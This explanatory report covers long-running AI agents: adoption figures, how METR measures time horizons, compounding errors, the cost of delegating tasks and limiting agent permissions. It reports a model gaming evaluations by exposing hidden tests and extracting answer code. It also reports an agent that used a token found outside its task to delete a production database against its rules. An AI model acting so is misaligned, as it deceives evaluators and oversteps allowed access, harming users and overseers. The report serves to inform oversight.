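# Long-running AI agents in engineering, research and deployment work: how they are used, how they fail and how their work is checked

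## How assistants moved from single answers to long runs

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Most people first used these models as chat assistants. In this single-turn use, the model takes one request and returns one answer, which a person reads before doing anything with it. More recently, the companies that build the models have also sold agents. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal and chooses each next step itself. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a file editor or a computer's command line, and the model uses them by writing commands in an agreed format. Other ordinary software, called the harness, runs those commands, stores the model's notes and sets its permissions.

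Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the field has no agreed definition of an agent. Its working definition is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. A chat window that only returns text does not meet this definition.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rough timeline of the change in the company's own engineering. Staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then for about two years asked chatbots for short snippets and copied them into their editors. From 2025, agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. By mid-2026, agents were also running the code and passing hours of work to other agents.

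### One bug, fixed twice

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax on some orders. A developer suspects one function, copies it into a chat window and asks what is wrong with it. The model returns a corrected version and two paragraphs of explanation. She reads them, sees that the new code relies on a tax table the shop does not have, and points this out. The model returns a second version, which looks right. She pastes it into the file, runs the shop's tests and saves the change. She made every change to the shop's code herself, and the bad first answer wasted only the minute she spent reading it.

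Now she gives the same bug to an agent, asking it in one sentence to find out why orders with a separate delivery address show the wrong tax and to fix it. The harness passes her request to the model together with a list of tools. The model replies with a command to search the code for "tax". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model replies with a command to open one of the files. Each of these tool calls is an action. A dozen actions later, the agent has located the fault (the calculation uses the billing address), edited two files and started the test suite. Three tests fail. The agent reads the error messages, edits again and reruns the tests, which pass. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that somebody reviews before merging it.

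A turn is the agent's work between two human inputs, so everything the agent does from her first message to the pull request is one turn. If she comments on the pull request and the agent resumes, a second turn begins. A run is everything from the first request to the last edit. She ends up with a tidy pull request and passing tests, but she did not see the search or the failed first attempt, and she cannot tell from the test results alone whether the agent repaired the calculation or rewrote the three tests.

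### What changes when the model acts

Long runs differ from single answers most plainly in the number of steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. Very roughly, a session is a chain of forty actions, each of which builds on earlier ones. If each action had a 99% chance of being right and the agent never caught a mistake, a chain of forty would be free of errors about two-thirds of the time, and a chain of a hundred a little more than a third of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic where a failing test exposes a mistake in time. Software offers many such tests, which may be part of the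 reason agents became common there first.

Those actions also take effect before anyone reads about them, unlike an answer in a chat window, which has no effect until somebody uses it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster while the crashes were still happening. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, for work that would normally take two to three days. The access that made this quick would also have let a wrong guess affect running jobs. Most actions carry less risk than that. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from outside customers' software, Anthropic judged only 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

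Agents can also work through several steps without a person approving each one. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but users can switch this off, and experienced users do so more often. Among the sampled tool calls from customers' software, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because the Claude model doing the classifying sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. A developer who approves a plan still leaves most decisions about how to carry it out to the agent. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

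Long runs also face a limit that chat users seldom notice. A model can take into account only a certain amount of text at one time, its context window, and every file the agent opens and every test report it reads uses up some of it. Our developer's exchange about one function fits easily, but a run of several hours may not. When it doesn't, the harness has to replace the earlier part with a summary, a step known as compaction, or restart the model from saved notes. If she had added to her request that the agent must leave the invoicing code alone, the model would still have that instruction after compaction only if the summary included it.

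Finally, the agent produces more than its user can read. Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn in Anthropic's sessions, so a small job of four turns could produce nearly 10,000 words. For users whom the classifier rated as experts in their task, it wrote about 3,200 words per prompt. Across an organisation, there is far too much output for people to read. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and recorded more than a billion agent decisions over the month. Automated monitors examined the decisions and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, while about 50 cases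 a week went to a human.

### The longest turns grew and the typical turn did not

Anthropic measures a Claude Code turn from when the agent starts working to when it stops because it has finished, it has a question or the user has interrupted it. Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

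The growth was almost entirely in the very longest turns. Even in January, fewer than one in a thousand interactive turns lasted a full hour.

The cause of the rise in the longest turns is unclear. Faster models and helper agents working in parallel shorten turns, while more ambitious requests lengthen them, and Anthropic can measure only the net result. The rise was smooth across several model releases. The company argues that better models alone would have produced jumps, so users' growing trust and improvements to the product probably also contributed. After mid-January, however, the longest turns shortened somewhat. The number of users had doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from their holidays may have brought more tightly defined tasks. The newsletter Latent Space interprets the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when a new model, Opus 4.6, was released,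 which fits the smooth-growth account less well.

Anthropic also offers an explanation for the flat median. New users give an agent less freedom, so a rapid influx of them could hold the median down even as established users' turns grew longer. This is plausible, but testing it would require following the same users from month to month, because percentiles for the whole user base don't separate new users from established ones.

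A larger gap is that public data are thinnest on the long, unattended runs that matter most here. The turn-duration chart covers only interactive sessions, so it omits agents that are started by a timer or called by another program. The study of 400,000 sessions also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. When customers' own software calls Claude, the company sees individual actions but cannot reliably join them into runs. The real tail of run lengths therefore probably extends well past 45 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides data from outside the company, combining proprietary Claude Code telemetry with productivity signals from GitHub, a code-hosting site. It also focuses on the top percentile of turns, and its telemetry comes from only one product.

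Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. It concludes that people give agents less latitude than the agents could handle. The company acknowledges that the comparison is loose. The five-hour figure, called a time horizon, measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need, while the 45 minutes are elapsed time, during which users were free to interrupt.

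The content of typical sessions changed, even if turns stayed short. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic's estimate of what the average session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%, though the company considers these prices too coarse to take literally. The change in the kind of work may matter as much as the length to people who judge an agent's work, because a bug fix usually comes with tests, while a data analysis often does not and a deployment takes effect at once.

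### Who uses agents

Software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled tool calls from Anthropic's customers, and no other field exceeded a few percent. Counting tool calls somewhat overstates the lead, because coding involves long series of small file edits. Not all Claude Code users work in software. Anthropic's classifier could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions, and the fastest-growing occupations outside software were management, sales and law.

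Claude Code alone made 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic says the share of GitHub projects with any coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

Figures for business as a whole are newer but less precise. Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards, tracks what its customers pay for. The German investor article *Anthropic Aktie* reports that in Ramp's November 2026 numbers, 44.8% of firms paid for Anthropic's products, up from about 20% at the start of the year, and 40.6% paid for OpenAI's. Some of these subscriptions may cover only a chat window, so the figures are at most upper limits on how many firms in the sample use the two companies' agents. Ramp's customers also include many technology and growth companies and do not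 represent the American economy. Just 1% of firms bring in 80% of the two companies' revenue. Turn lengths also show heavy use concentrated among a few.

### What Anthropic reports about its own engineering

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production, up from low single digits before it released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution software has gaps and because other programs, not people, generated some of the remaining lines.

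Because a high share does not by itself mean that more gets done, Anthropic also looks at lines of code merged per engineer per day. This figure stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer stretches. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. The 130 research staff who answered a poll in March gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain in their own productivity, and the company suspects that even this was too high.

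Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports later figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024. Compared with the eightfold figure for the previous quarter, this would mean that output per engineer grew more than fivefold in about three months. Some of that increase may come from a change in what was measured. The earlier figure describes merged code from the typical engineer, while the later one is an average of code "contributed", which a few people with many agents can raise considerably. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution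 or make clear how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits. Anthropic, which sells the product whose output it is counting, also warns investors in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

The filing also values Anthropic's internal use of Claude at customer prices, a measure that doesn't depend on lines of code. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and in April it passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay. This is strong evidence that the company ran its models far more, but it doesn't show what the extra use produced.

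Anthropic tried to grade the work itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The tax bug that went from one sentence to a pull request would be at AL4. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes the 26%, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. None of the measured work reached AL5.

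The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may be a transformation, but a share above a threshold can also jump when a lot of work moves a short distance across it. If much of Anthropic's research was already close to the line between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the models, or in how people briefed them, would have moved a good deal of it across. The grading may also give too little weight to work that leaves few written traces, because Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

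### How much outsiders can check

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had noted that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the public data are mainly capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far automation has gone in real work. It proposes that developers and third parties track other quantities, including the share of research spending that goes to capital and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up with its speed. Anthropic's index and its companion figures on monitoring and computing power partly meet this proposal, and the company believes that other developers could reproduce the method on their own data with a third party to validate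 it.

METR, an outside research organisation that tests what AI models can do, had access to non-public information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own part in the research probably explains most of the speed-up. This gives some independent support to the claim that agents are doing consequential work at Anthropic. It doesn't confirm that Claude's share of merged code is 80%, because a company could double its pace of progress with a share well above or below that.

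Readers cannot retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and did so. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers shared its uncertainty.

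## Deciding which tasks to hand over

Anyone who gives an agent an afternoon's work needs to know roughly how likely the agent is to finish it. The most widely cited estimates come from METR, which also assessed the speed-up at Anthropic. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

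### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For some tasks, METR lacks reliable timings and uses experts' estimates. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long.

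A model then attempts every task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for the original suite. Software scores the results. People then review any run that looks like reward hacking, which means satisfying the test by a route that does not do the intended task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

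chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the task's length in human time, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length H, the success rate is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve falls to 80%.

This calculation doesn't include the agent's own running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, Claude repaired the crashing training jobs at Anthropic in hours instead of days. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can usefully run for 12 hours.

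The human times also come from testers with little background knowledge, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer new to the project. A developer who has maintained the online shop for years might fix the tax bug in 20 minutes, while a stranger would need two hours. On METR's scale, the bug is closer to a two-hour task.

When METR measures a task's length, it counts only work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task. By the same reasoning, Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic were separate tasks averaging little more than a working day each, rather than one four-year task. Many big jobs can be divided like this, and doing so is often the easiest way to bring them within an agent's range, provided that someone also checks whether the pieces work together.

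### Readings at the edge of the scale

Time horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put the 50% horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at roughly four months. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May.

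The larger estimates are very uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the best models now pass some of the hardest tasks in its suite. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours from this suite are unreliable.

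In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate of the 50% time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating runs as failures, its usual method, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those runs raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

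METR considers none of the three figures robust, and judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, but says the review changed none of its conclusions. For users, the gap between 11 hours and 270 shows how much an agent's apparent ability depends on how its work is checked. A company that accepts whatever passes its tests would have counted Sol's cheating as finished work.

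METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Fast progress on tasks that software can grade may therefore be poor evidence that an agent can choose a research direction.

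### Whether errors compound

Small risks multiply over long tasks, which is a common objection to giving them to agents. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. The usual reply is that agents correct themselves, as the shop developer's agent did when three tests failed. If an agent catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

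Long tasks are not impossible for an agent that corrects its own errors, but the errors it misses still compound. At 1,000 steps, the self-correcting agent's chance of success is back down to 37%. Repairing nine errors in ten lets an agent complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate, but extending them tenfold again would require it to repair 99 in 100. How many errors an agent notices depends on the task as well as the model. For example, a wrong guess about what a spreadsheet column means may never produce an error message.

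In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues pointed out that small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can take about 69 steps before its chance of a flawless run falls to half, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps. They also tested execution by itself, using a task that needed no plan or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn it had to look up the words in the prompt and add their numbers to a running total.

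Larger models kept the total correct for far more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new mistakes the model made. Larger models still had this problem, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it and also completed many more steps in one turn. The task gave models no sign that their total was wrong, so the experiment measured how often models make mistakes more than how well they recover from them.

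In the following months, METR's estimates rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had attributed earlier growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Such growth suggests that agents can recover from some errors.

However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, found that failures compound as tasks get longer. In long software conversations, for example, agents reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had failed. Much of this evidence comes from models that newer ones outperform, so the failure rates are out of date even if the same behaviours persist.

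The review also suggests that correction works best when something outside the model checks the work. On a travel-planning benchmark, reasoning models produced a plan that met every constraint about 10% of the time, while the best combination of these models and external checking programs reached about 65%. A study of ten leading agents found that giving them more attempts did not reliably help, because an agent often could not identify which attempt had solved the task.

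In a small test by the technology outlet VentureBeat, models' success depended heavily on the type of fault. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that VentureBeat planted five problems in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave each of four models three attempts at each. All four models succeeded on every attempt when the cause lay close to the symptom, but none ever succeeded when two errors hid each other.

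### What a 50% horizon leaves out

An agent fails about half the tasks at its 50% horizon, a rate few people would accept from a contractor. Requiring more reliability can make the horizon much shorter. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and only 27 minutes at 80%.

A simple model predicts a smaller drop. Suppose the agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task's length. For Opus 4.5, the chance of success then halves with each further 4 hours 49 minutes:

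chance of success = 0.5^(t / H)

Setting the left side to 80% gives t = H × (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), or about 0.32 × H, which is 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured figure is less than a third of that. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant failure rate, the 80% figure would be 44 minutes.

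The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty more than the simple model allows. Some half-hour tasks contain an obstacle the agent cannot get past, and some eight-hour tasks are long but straightforward. For example, METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would be expected to succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64.

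This limits how much a second attempt can help. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern of results, the rate would rise only to about 58%, assuming even odds on the tasks with mixed results, because a third of the tasks fail however often the agent tries. A buyer gains more by learning which kinds of task the agent always fails than by retrying.

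Some newer benchmarks report consistency as well as average success. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of analysts' work correctly on all five attempts. An agent with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would get about the same score as one that always answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and always failed the rest. A user could catch many of the first agent's errors by comparing several attempts, but this wouldn't help when an agent gives the same wrong answer every time.

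The exact 80% figures should also be treated with some caution. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Because difficulty changes so little within the range, a slight change in success rates can move a horizon there by many minutes, and Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes is one of those affected. Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

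### Success rates on companies' own work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: software can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large share of workers. More narrowly, anyone using the horizon to choose tasks should expect it to be too high for messy work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when grading covers the whole result and not just what software can test.

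OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its own researchers delegate. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), so a task that counts as a success can still take up some of a person's time.

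OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents complete research tasks unaided. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that from March to October the unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) adds OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

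The kind of work made a bigger difference than its length:

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software that runs finished models | 25% |

Monitoring tasks may be shorter, which would explain some of the spread. Even so, a single horizon for "research" would hide success rates ranging from nearly four in five to one in four.

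*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for the companies' internal work. The estimates are about nine minutes for Google and about 16 minutes for OpenAI, whose figure Naam raised to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

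Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by how long people new to a project take, and Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves a factor of three or four, which messier tasks and stricter grading could explain. Agents with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes can still be useful on longer work. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that agents succeed about half the time on tasks of about two hours, so success declines slowly with length, as it did for Opus 4.5.

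Measured success rates also depend on who judges the work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded. Epoch AI judged models by the standards it uses for its own employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met those standards, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

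### Weighing the costs

A success rate is most useful beside a set of prices. Suppose that converting the online shop's old orders to a new format costs $800 when a person does it. An agent costs $60, and a colleague needs $150 worth of time to review its work. In the reviewer's judgement the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and a person redoes the failures by hand. The expected cost is:

$60 + $150 + (40% × $800) = $530

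At these illustrative prices, the agent breaks even at a success rate of only 26%, as long as the reviewer catches every failure. The 50% horizon is therefore not a cut-off, and a user with a cheap and reliable check can save money by handing over tasks well beyond it.

If there is also a 5% chance that the reviewer misses an error that costs the shop $10,000, the expected loss is $500. This raises the agent's total to $1,030, more than the person's $800. At these prices, the agent is worth using only if the chance of such an error is below 2.7%. If a further $150 of review cut that chance from 5% to 1%, the total would fall to $780. If people also made such errors 2% of the time, doing the job by hand would cost $1,000. The agent's total without the extra review would then be $1,110, including the cost of errors people made when redoing its failures.

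The model's fee often matters less than the cost of reviewing its work. In a VentureBeat test reported by Playtech, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8.90 per successful fix, counting the cost of failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $3.22. Fable succeeded on only one more of the 15 attempts than Opus. A few minutes of a developer's time can cost more than either fix. But fees add up with heavy use. According to TechRadar, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October.

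Handing over a task is worthwhile when it is expected to cost less than having a person do it, counting the agent's fee, the review, redoing failures and any unnoticed errors. Task length matters because it affects the success rate, which a company can best estimate from its own records for that kind of work. Until those records exist, tasks shorter than the model's 80% horizon are a sensible place to start. A longer task can still be worth handing over if it is easy to check and the agent's changes are easy to undo, because a failure then costs little more than the fee and the review. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, it is better to divide the task into pieces that each have a clear test, or to give it to a person.

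Whether an error can be undone matters because a check may come too late to prevent it. Someone can correct a wrong figure in a draft a week later, but a mistaken refund will already have gone out. When an error could be both serious and permanent, the agent can still prepare the change, but a person should check it and carry out the last step.

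## Limiting what the agent can reach

A person can reserve the last step of a risky change for themselves only if the agent can't take it. A wrong command in a chat is only a suggestion, but the harness runs an agent's commands immediately, with all the permissions of the agent's account.

Those rights matter more in long runs because the agent takes more actions and meets more obstacles, such as a missing file or an expired password, which it may try to get around without asking anyone. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of its customers' tool calls, a chain of 40 actions would include at least one irreversible action 27% of the time, and a chain of 400 would 96% of the time. The user will have wanted most of these actions, but anyone who leaves an agent alone for hours should expect it to do something irreversible and should decide beforehand what that could be.

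The usual answer is to give an account only the rights its task needs, which security engineers call least privilege. The online shop's agent needs to read and edit a copy of the code, run the tests and open a pull request. It doesn't need access to the customer database, the payment service or the developer's email.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The database held the live data that PocketOS's customers depended on, and was hosted by Railway, a cloud company. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours after the deletion, before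 he knew whether Railway could recover the data.

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate set-up for trying out changes, when it found a mismatch in a credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system). Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database's files. It needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The volume named in the request held production data, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

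When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is weaker evidence than the confession Crane calls it, because a model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. But the agent did quote a rule against running destructive commands that the user had not requested, which Crane says matches Cursor's published instructions to its agent. He concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

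Crane writes that Railway's tokens all carry full rights and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that a token could already be limited to one workspace, one project or a single environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to end up with too much access. A token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion. But none of these tokens appears to limit what its holder can do within the area it covers, so a token created to manage production's domains could probably still have deleted production's database.

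The loss looked permanent for days. The newest backup Crane could recover himself was three months old, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database from the off-site disaster backups it keeps for all its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the data were back, apparently in full, and reproduced Crane's announcement of 27 April. Railway's dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. The API now has the same delay.

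Another Railway customer later asked for the same kind of recovery in a support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside the database had deleted this customer's data but left the volume in place. The reply called the incidents "two very different scenarios" because the snapshot used to recover PocketOS's data was a safeguard against deleting a volume.

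### The deletion of 48,218 working files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of a project. The post is no longer online, and the press coverage is based on it, so this is one user's account.

According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the developer had asked the agent to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. The agent was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the last, the agent had to clear out an old test copy and build a new one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the computer, in this case to the live files.

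The agent wrote its own clean-up script. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script guarded against symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but not against junctions, so it followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the old test copy. The agent itself noticed the damage and told the developer to stop and read its message, but the script had already finished.

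Unlike PocketOS's agent, which broke a rule, this one seems to have tried to follow its instructions but made a programming mistake. The developer had already told it to leave the originals alone, so better instructions would not have helped.

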